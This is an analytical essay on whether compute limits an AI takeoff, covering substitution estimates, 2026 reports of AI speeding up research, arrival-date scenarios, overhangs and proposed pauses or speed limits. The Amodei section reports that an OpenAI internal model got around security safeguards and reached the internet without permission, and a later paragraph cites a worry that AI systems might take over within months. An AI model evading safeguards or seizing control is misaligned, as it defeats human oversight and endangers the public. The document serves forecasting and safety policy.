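Forethought's note, published a few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper, answers Epoch AI's version of the objection. Its strongest argument is that economists' estimates imply absurdly low speed limits. At σ = 0.5, trillions of superintelligent researchers could only double the pace of software progress. Forethought finds any limit below a tenfold speedup implausible, because such researchers would have far better ideas, stop failing tests early and run smaller ones, an option with no equivalent in a washing machine factory.

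The limit also depends on where the calculation starts. If one slow researcher had all of today's compute, the same formula with σ at 0.83 would put the limit at 32 times that person's pace, but a present-day AI company surely works faster than that. Applying the formula to today's companies assumes that they happen to have labour and compute in balance.

Forethought then argues that compute matters only because it is used to run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. One objection is that only near-full-size experiments count. Forethought replies that the world could run fewer and fewer of those over the previous ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of AI compute, but algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence for the decade as a whole. It is weaker for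 recent years, because the largest known run used about the same share of the world's AI chips in 2025 as in 2022, so the number of large experiments the world could run may hardly have changed.

Economists' estimates describe the effect of adding more workers, but AGIs could also be smarter and faster. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The economists' estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a thousandfold change.

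Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. It thinks that in this range compute would hardly limit the early stages of an acceleration but could well stop the later ones. Judging by the table, the limit would begin to matter a little earlier, since with 1,000 times the labour, research is already three times slower at 0.83 than at 1. Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance of gaining five orders of magnitude in effective compute within a year without new hardware.

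### What AI companies reported in 2026

The most detailed evidence on research speed comes from Anthropic. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

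METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check the part that matters most here.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that training compute supplies part of the progress, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally and σ is 1, labour must have risen by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster research also makes new ideas harder to find sooner, which raises her guess to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

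A tenfold increase in labour is too small to distinguish the views, though. In the table, it makes software progress 1.8 to 3.2 times as fast across all values of σ, and Cotra estimates two to three times. The rows differ clearly only when labour has grown at least a hundredfold.

Anthropic's compute was also growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the company's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have bought them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both are four times what they would otherwise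 have been, the extra labour makes research 2.1 times as fast, and the extra compute multiplies that speed by another 1.9. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates, from ratings by the company's own models, that its AI, Claude, led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The rapid rise is more informative than the level, because a model's judgement of who led a project is hard to check, but it doesn't show whether compute will become the limit. According to gentic.news, Anthropic has outlined three possible futures, and compute determines the pace of progress in the one where AI builds its own successors. The company considers another more likely, in which people still set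 the direction and AI makes them far more productive.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, although AI had automated parts of it. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. This fits the view that compute matters most, at least while people still steer most of the work. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that at the end of November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. AI could have helped with recent models without much changing the long-run pace, but the two statements differ in emphasis, and the interview gives no figure to compare with the report's.

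The cost of running AI researchers is falling faster than the cost of other uses of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents is growing 4.6-fold a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute, based on chip sales and an index of how well each chip runs agents. If this continued, compute for experiments would become scarce relative to AI labour. Most of the additional growth came from newer chips, so a company that stopped buying hardware would lose that part. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

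In November, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier. Everyone who wrote the update now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless a deliberate slowdown prevents it. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In the first quarter, one of them expected a lesser milestone, AI that makes human programmers dispensable, in mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

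Their main evidence is the speed-up at Anthropic, so the forecast adds little independent support. It also depends on an assumption about compute. The AI Futures Project model measures distance to its milestones in effective compute, and METR (2026) notes that it combines labour and compute roughly as σ = 1 implies. Under that assumption, more labour always speeds up research, although doubling labour less than doubles the speed. If σ is really 0.7, the forecast is too fast for the period after full automation but may be about right for the run-up.

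No leading company has yet kept its research compute flat while its AI workforce grew, which would be the clearest test.

### How much weight headroom deserves

The table below again uses the gap of two orders of magnitude between AGI and far stronger AI. It assumes that AGIs supply 1,000 times today's research labour, that software would improve threefold a year without them, and that ideas don't get harder to find. The last column quadruples the compute for every use at once.

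| σ | Time with fixed compute | Time with four times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 months | 4 months |
| 0.71 | 10 months | 2 months |
| 0.83 | 5 months | 4 weeks |
| 1 | 7 weeks | 8 days |

The additional compute directly covers 0.6 of the two orders of magnitude and makes research four times as fast, so it shortens the time by the same proportion in every row. The shortest times are unrealistic because just training a new model takes weeks or months.

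New fabs take two to three years, so a developer could get four times the compute this quickly only by reallocating existing compute. Spending headroom matters a great deal if σ is near 0.5, somewhat if it is near 0.7, and very little if it is near 1 or higher. Chips already on order when AGI arrives could still help in the middle rows.

If large experiments are what limits progress, the effect of new chips also depends on how the developer uses them. Suppose it doubles its compute and makes both its largest training run and its experiments twice as big. It can then run no more near-full-size experiments than before. The extra compute goes into a larger successor model, and research speeds up only if the developer limits the growth of its training runs.

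Low returns to software research would make headroom important even if labour could easily replace compute. With *r* at 0.5 and fixed hardware, the fifth doubling of software would take 16 years. If compute doubled every year instead, software would eventually double every year too. This is because the number of AI researchers would grow fourfold a year, twofold from new chips and twofold from better software, and at these returns a fourfold increase in research doubles software once. Once compute stopped growing, software progress would gradually slow.

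Spending headroom can therefore be almost irrelevant only if returns are high and σ is close to 1 or above. Current evidence is consistent with that combination but doesn't establish it. Even Forethought, which doubts that compute is a hard limit, leaves at least a 60% chance that software alone won't increase effective compute by five orders of magnitude in a year. That is a demanding standard, since effective compute now grows by about one order of magnitude a year from software and hardware together, and a smaller gain could still produce a very fast takeoff.

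## Comparing early and late arrival with numbers

An AGI that arrives late would probably start with far more computing power than one that arrives early, but its computing power would then grow more slowly. People often confuse the starting amount with the growth rate when they argue about early and late arrival, so the four cases below show the two separately.

### Four arrival dates

In the early case, AGI arrives at the end of 2027, while spending is still rising fast. This is close to the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). In the plateau case, AGI arrives at the end of 2032, after spending has levelled off. That date comes from METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which assumes that compute keeps growing and algorithms keep improving at their early-2026 rates. The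 2040s case uses the end of 2045, the latest of three dates that Forethought has compared. In the bust case, investors lose patience in 2028, but AGI still arrives at the end of 2032.

The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- At the end of 2026 the world has AI chips equal to 52 million H100s, including 32 million sold that year. Sales grow 2.5-fold in 2027, to 80 million.
- From 2028, AI can take little more chip capacity from phones and PCs. The chip area for AI grows 14% a year, as fast as the fabs, and each square millimetre becomes 1.35 times as fast, so sales of compute grow 1.54-fold a year.
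- The spending ceiling is 2% of world output. In the plateau and 2040s cases, spending reaches it in late 2028, partly because buyers bid up prices. Fabs that are already under construction keep opening until the end of 2030. Chip area then grows 3% a year, in line with the economy, and sales grow 1.39-fold.
- In the bust case, spending falls to 60% of its 2026 level and stays there. That is roughly what Wachter and Wachter's calculation gives if AI makes no further jump in productivity.
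- AGI makes no difference to chip sales in its first year, because buyers have already ordered that year's chips. From the second year, chips improve at twice the usual pace. Chip area grows 18% a year, or 3% if spending is at its ceiling.
- After a bust, chipmakers need only a year to give AI back the chip area it had in 2027.
- Chips never wear out.

| Case | Spending headroom | Compute on arrival, in H100-equivalents | Growth after one year | Growth after three years |
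|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, end of 2027 | 1.8 | 132 million | 1.9-fold | 8.3-fold |
| Plateau, end of 2032 | 1 | 1.7 billion | 1.5-fold | 3.9-fold |
| 2040s, end of 2045 | 1 | 146 billion | 1.4-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Bust, end of 2032 | 5.3 | 480 million | 2.0-fold | 8.8-fold |

In the early case, companies buy 80 × 1.54 = 123 million H100-equivalents in the first year, which raises the total from 132 million to 255 million. They buy 265 million in the second year and 569 million in the third, bringing the total to 1.1 billion, which is still less than the total in the plateau case on the day AGI arrives.

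Money accounts for little of the difference in growth. Suppose AGI raised the ceiling in the plateau case, so that chip area could grow 18% a year from the second year. Compute would then grow 4.6-fold in three years instead of 3.9-fold, still far below the 8.3-fold of the early case. Most of the gap comes from the size of the existing stock. The last year's sales make up 61% of all the AI chips in the world in the early case, compared with 33% in the plateau case and 28% in the 2040s case, so another year of sales increases the stock by a larger percentage in the early case.

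The 2045 figure is the least certain because it assumes chips keep improving 1.35-fold a year for almost two decades. If they improved only 1.2-fold a year from 2033, the total would be 45 billion, still about 340 times the total in the early case. Scrapping chips after five years would reduce the 2045 figure by less than a fifth. Electricity is a smaller problem than one might expect from these totals, because power use depends on chip area rather than computing speed. The plateau case needs about 300 gigawatts on average, or 9% of the electricity the world uses now.

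These are world totals, and a single developer could grow faster by obtaining a larger share of the chips. A developer might gain more from doing so in a late case, because one percent of the 2045 stock is eleven times as much compute as the whole world has in the early case. But by then most of those chips would be doing work that customers depend on, and the developer would have to outbid those customers.

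### Does a richer economy leave more room?

An economy that grows 3% a year is only 1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.8 times as large after 20 years. If spending on AI grew 1.6-fold a year, as TrendForce expects for 2027, it would use up that extra headroom in 15 months.

Even 1.8 is probably too high, because headroom is the ratio of the spending ceiling to actual spending. Economic growth raises the ceiling, but it also raises the profits and tax revenue that pay for AI, so spending is likely to rise too. Growth adds headroom only if spending rises more slowly than the ceiling. If AI companies invest 1% of world output in both 2027 and 2047, and the ceiling is 2% in both years, headroom is 2 in both years, no matter how much the world economy has grown.

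| Change over 20 years | Factor | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| World economy grows 3% a year | 1.8 | Raises the ceiling |
| World economy grows 6% a year | 3.2 | Raises the ceiling |
| World economy grows 12% a year | 9.6 | Raises the ceiling |
| Chips improve 1.2-fold a year | 38 | Raises compute on arrival |
| Chips improve 1.35-fold a year | 400 | Raises compute on arrival |

Earlier AI might greatly speed up economic growth. At the 12% annual growth in Potlogea and Ho's simulation, the spending ceiling would rise almost tenfold in twenty years. But spending would probably keep up, since investors would have seen AI triple or quadruple the growth rate and would want more of it.

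Cheaper compute has a much larger effect than wealth, but it doesn't add headroom either. When a dollar buys 400 times as much compute, that applies to a developer's existing budget as well as any extra money. The developer starts with far more compute, but it can still double its spending only as many times as before.

A fall in spending adds headroom. In the bust case, headroom rises from 1.8 to 5.3 within five years. Lower spending multiplies it by about 2.6, and economic growth by less than 1.2. The added headroom is also unusually quick to use, because the fabs from before the bust still exist and are making other products. In practice, some fabs might not survive, because chipmakers that had lost their best customers might close older lines, and engineers would leave.

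The argument from a richer economy is therefore right that a late AGI would have more compute, but the reason is cheaper chips, not greater wealth. Unless something has held spending down, the argument is wrong about how fast compute would grow after AGI.

### What a late date would reveal about AGI

The date AGI arrives is evidence about how hard it was to build and what had been missing until then. The table does not account for this and uses the same kind of AGI for every arrival date.

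Suppose, for illustration, that one copy of an AGI needs ten H100s to run. In the early case, the world's chips could run 13 million copies. If AGI arrives five years later because researchers took that long to find one missing idea, each copy may still need only ten H100s, and the world's chips in the plateau case could run 170 million copies. But if AGI is late because each copy needs 10,000 H100s and nobody could afford that before, the same chips could run only 170,000 copies. That is about an eightieth as many as in the early case, even though the world has thirteen times as much compute.

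Needing more compute to run each copy of an AGI reduces the number of copies, but needing more compute to train it doesn't necessarily do so. Davidson's model holds the compute needed to run each copy fixed, so an AGI that takes more compute to train starts with more copies. Under the usual rule for scaling up language models, a developer with 100 times the compute trains a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. Each copy takes ten times as much compute to run, but the training machine is 100 times as large, so it can run ten times as many copies. The number falls only if the compute needed per copy rises faster than the supply of chips, for example because the AGI has to reason at great length before every answer.

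By contrast, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares fully automated AI research arriving in 2027, 2035 and 2045. It expects the slowest takeoff in 2045, for two reasons. First, AI can speed up its own progress through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. These feedback loops run at different speeds, and AI will probably automate the faster ones earlier, so a late takeoff is more likely to depend on building factories. Second, if each improvement in AI is difficult, expensive or slow, AGI takes longer to reach and progress after it is slower too.

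The second reason is more convincing, and it fits Davidson's finding in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that easier AGI means a faster takeoff. But the reason wouldn't hold if AGI required only a single missing idea. Progress might then be very fast once somebody found that idea, because two decades of chips would already have been built.

However, the chips would have to be available. If weaker AI is already using them, a late idea causes a sudden jump only if it makes AI far better all at once. Such an idea seems less likely in 2032, when developers will probably still be testing every promising idea on every chip they can get, than in 2045 after a long stagnation.

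Forecasters using detailed models also expect a later takeoff to be slower because compute would be growing more slowly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI had progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff that their scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Before counting any help from AI, they expected it to take even longer, because growth in training compute and research staff would slow. They have since moved their dates earlier again because of much faster progress in 2026, but their reasoning about compute still applies to any AGI that arrives after the boom.

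### The case for using up headroom early

If headroom makes a takeoff faster, developers could try to use it up beforehand. Hadshar and Lintz set out this argument in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. They thought it was strongest if using up the headroom would bring AGI forward only a little or lengthen the takeoff a lot.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a toy model on the same forum, suggests the opposite. Its author had suspected that investing early would soften the takeoff, but changed their mind after building the model. The model adds three quantities, each measured in orders of magnitude: money invested, computation per dollar and capability per computation. Takeoff begins when the sum reaches 36, which stands for 10³⁶ operations. Each quantity has a limit, and its overhang is how much it can still grow when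 takeoff begins.

Because takeoff always begins at the same total, a company can shrink one overhang only by leaving the others larger. If investors have put in ten times more money by the time AGI arrives, its algorithms or chips will be ten times less efficient than they would otherwise have been. That is bad for anyone who wants a slow takeoff, because AGIs could improve software very quickly, while raising more money takes months or years even after AGI.

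A larger investment also pays for a larger training machine, which can run more AI researchers as soon as training ends. In the model, the pace of software progress after AGI is proportional to the fourth root of investment, so 16 times the money doubles the pace. When companies use up their investment headroom three times as fast before takeoff, the maximum speed of takeoff rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Without the effect of the additional AI researchers, it rises only from 25.5 to 28.

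The author calls these speeds illustrative, and nobody should take them literally. At 24 orders of magnitude a year, AI would improve tenfold every 15 days, less time than it takes to train a large model. The author spent 33 hours on the post, chose several inputs arbitrarily and left out the safety research lost if AGI came sooner. The direction of the result is more credible, because takeoff also sped up when the author raised investment growth in Davidson's much more detailed model.

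Early investment speeds up the takeoff only if AGI arrives before spending reaches its ceiling, as in the early case. If AGI is far enough away, spending will reach the ceiling first whatever companies do now. Investing early then doesn't change the takeoff's speed, and it gives researchers more years to study capable models.

A reader replied that the model underestimates the benefit of spending quickly. The model treats the money overhang as fixed, but the overhang was doubling every couple of years as the world spent more on AI chips. A developer who quickly raises its share of those chips gives the overhang less time to grow. This reply was good when most of the growth in chip supply didn't depend on any one developer. It is weaker in late 2026 because AI companies' orders now pay for much of that growth, so a company that buys chips to use up the overhang also helps pay for the fabs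 that will make more.

Another objection, from a commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post, is that nobody can choose a slow takeoff. Companies can speed up or hold back, but the rest depends mostly on the technology. The commenter still favoured speeding up, treating the choice as a bet between two equally likely worlds.

| World | Chance of survival if companies speed up | Chance of survival if they don't |
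|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff is possible and AI is very hard to control | 0% | 1% |
| Overhangs matter and AI is only tricky to control | 50% | 5% |
| Average | 25% | 3% |

The commenter made these numbers up as an illustration, and nearly the whole result comes from the jump from 5% to 50%. Using up headroom can't justify such a jump, given the figures in the scenario table. Compute grows 3.9-fold over three years in the plateau case, compared with 8.3-fold in the early case, but the first AGI also starts with thirteen times as much compute.

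### What a pause would freeze

The toy model also implies that if a pause stops research on algorithms while investment and chips continue to grow, developers will have more software improvements left to find when it ends. A commenter under Hadshar and Lintz's post guessed that better algorithms and better hardware contribute about equally to progress. On that basis, the commenter estimated that a six-month pause gains six months now but loses three later, because hardware improvements during the pause would provide three months' worth of progress.

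Davidson's calculation with present figures allows a check. Software supplies about half of the yearly growth in effective compute, and chip price-performance about 15%. What a pause loses depends on what it stops:

- If it stops algorithm research and large training runs but companies keep buying chips, the other half of the growth accumulates. About three months of progress are waiting after six months, as the commenter guessed.
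- If it also stops chip purchases, only better chip designs accumulate, worth about one month.
- If it stops only the large training runs, researchers can keep improving algorithms on small models, and nearly all six months of progress may be waiting.

The pause in the first item is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than two months now. One commenter put the figure at ten months for safety research, which would mean the pause is not worthwhile. Stopping chip purchases as well would raise the break-even point from two months to between six and seven.

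The table shows how a longer pause would affect compute, using the same growth rates as before. In this scenario, a three-year pause begins at the end of 2027, just before AGI would have arrived, and AGI follows as soon as the pause ends. The assumptions are that money isn't the limit, that chip designs keep improving during the pause, and that a ban on AI chip purchases also stops fab building, because chipmakers lose the customers who were paying for it. After a ban on purchases or on fab building, no new fab opens for three years.

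| What the pause freezes | Compute on arrival, in H100-equivalents | Growth after one year | Growth after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, AGI at the end of 2027 | 132 million | 1.9-fold | 8.3-fold |
| Large training runs | 740 million | 1.6-fold | 5.7-fold |
| Purchases of AI chips | 132 million | 3.0-fold | 13-fold |
| Fab building | 580 million | 1.5-fold | 3.8-fold |

A ban on large training runs alone produces the classic overhang, with more than five times as much compute when human-level AI arrives. The true figure would be lower because companies that can't train larger models have less reason to buy chips, though they would still need many to serve customers.

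A ban on chip purchases prevents that build-up. Compute grows fastest of all when the ban ends, because the production lines are ready and chip designs have improved for three years. Regulators could avoid much of the surge by lifting the ban in steps.

Freezing fab construction is the only one of the three that slows growth long after the pause ends, since new fabs take two to three years to build. It may also be easier to enforce. A commenter under Hadshar and Lintz's post argued that governments could coordinate a slowdown more easily in hardware factories than in software, because chipmaking depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries and only a few participants would have to slow down. ASML would be an obvious one. But a freeze on fabs does little in its first years, because existing fabs keep making chips. It would also make phones, cars and every other product with advanced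 chips more expensive.

One objection to the toy model's whole approach is that technical limits determine the speed of takeoff only if nobody is in control. People who can coordinate could go orders of magnitude slower than the technology allows, and a pause might be how they gain that control. This is the best argument for a pause, and calculating overhangs can't refute it. But their agreement would have to outlast the pause, because compute would surge just as companies returned to competing, making the agreement harder to keep.

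### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei's November 2026 proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), would restrict what developers do with their models but not how many chips they buy. It calls for legislation with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He had already called for slower progress that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

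The speed limit is a wait between training a new frontier model and using it to improve the next one. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 and may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

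Chip deliveries continue during these delays. The world's AI compute grows 2.6-fold a year, or about 4% in 14 days, 12% in six weeks and 27% in 90 days. None of these increases would add much to a takeoff.

The wait matters more when AI improves faster. If each new model takes three and a half months to train, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 13% and a 90-day wait by 86%. If AGIs could produce a new model every month, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by nearly half, and a 90-day wait would make it four times as long. A permanent 90-day wait allows at most four generations of models a year, however much compute or money a developer has. Unlike a one-time pause, it therefore directly limits takeoff speed.

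Developers might get around the rule by making larger improvements in each generation and by having the previous model continue doing research during the wait. A company that waits alone also loses ground to competitors, which may be why Anthropic chose 14 days. Amodei also wants to keep the US export controls that limit China's access to AI chips. Those controls restrict one country's purchases, and China could partly escape them by building its own fabs.

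Paul Christiano, who had earlier compared the value of a year now with half a year later, went further in November. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he called for a pause until AI alignment and security are in much better shape, and that he thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. If he is right about the timing, having a somewhat larger stock of chips afterward is a small drawback of a pause.

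### Early AGI and slow change

Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk probably exists because many people expect AGI soon but don't expect it to change the world quickly. Ten years ago people argued about whether AGI was 20 or 100 years away. Now even people who aren't very worried often expect it within a few years, but she suspects they expect a very slow takeoff.

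Cotra proposes to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. If AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields in 2028, the measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the fields then make in each calendar year. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would first improve itself for some months and then achieve centuries of progress within months or even days. On what Cotra calls the slow view, AI also has to automate the physical work of making chips and machines, so the change takes a few years. She suspects that most sceptics expect research to go only modestly faster, or to need AI just to maintain its old pace.

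In an interview by Wilbin (2026, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*), Cotra said she thinks there is a good chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from the age of hunter-gatherers. She said many people instead expect the next 25 or 50 years to resemble the last 25 or 50.

Sceptics who expect AGI in 2027 and little change afterwards need a reason other than a lack of spending headroom. Of the three cases without a bust, the early one has the fastest growth in compute after AGI. Even in the plateau case, which has no spending headroom, compute nearly quadruples in three years, and better algorithms add to that.

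A need for large experiments or low returns to software research might slow AI progress. Physical technology also needs laboratories, clinical trials and factories, which more AI chips don't supply. If compute limits progress, the time it takes to build fabs and power plants supports Cotra's slow view, in which the change takes years instead of weeks. It doesn't support the view that AI could do all scientific work while the economy continues to grow 2% a year.

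Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of AGI. Cotra notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a milder version of it. A milder AGI arrives earlier and is further from superintelligence, so the takeoff looks longer even if everyone agrees on when superintelligence will arrive. If one person expects AGI in 2027 and another in 2030, and both expect superintelligence in 2032, the first predicts a five-year takeoff and the second a two-year takeoff.

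Cotra says in a footnote that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect to wait longer for AI that fully automates science. This is the selection effect again, since whatever slows AI progress after AGI probably also delays AGI itself. Early AGI with a slow takeoff is still possible, because developers might reach AGI by spending heavily on chips, then find that better algorithms are hard to find and have to wait for fabs. But for that to happen in 2027, the bottleneck would have to appear just after AGI, and METR found no sign of one at Anthropic in October 2026.
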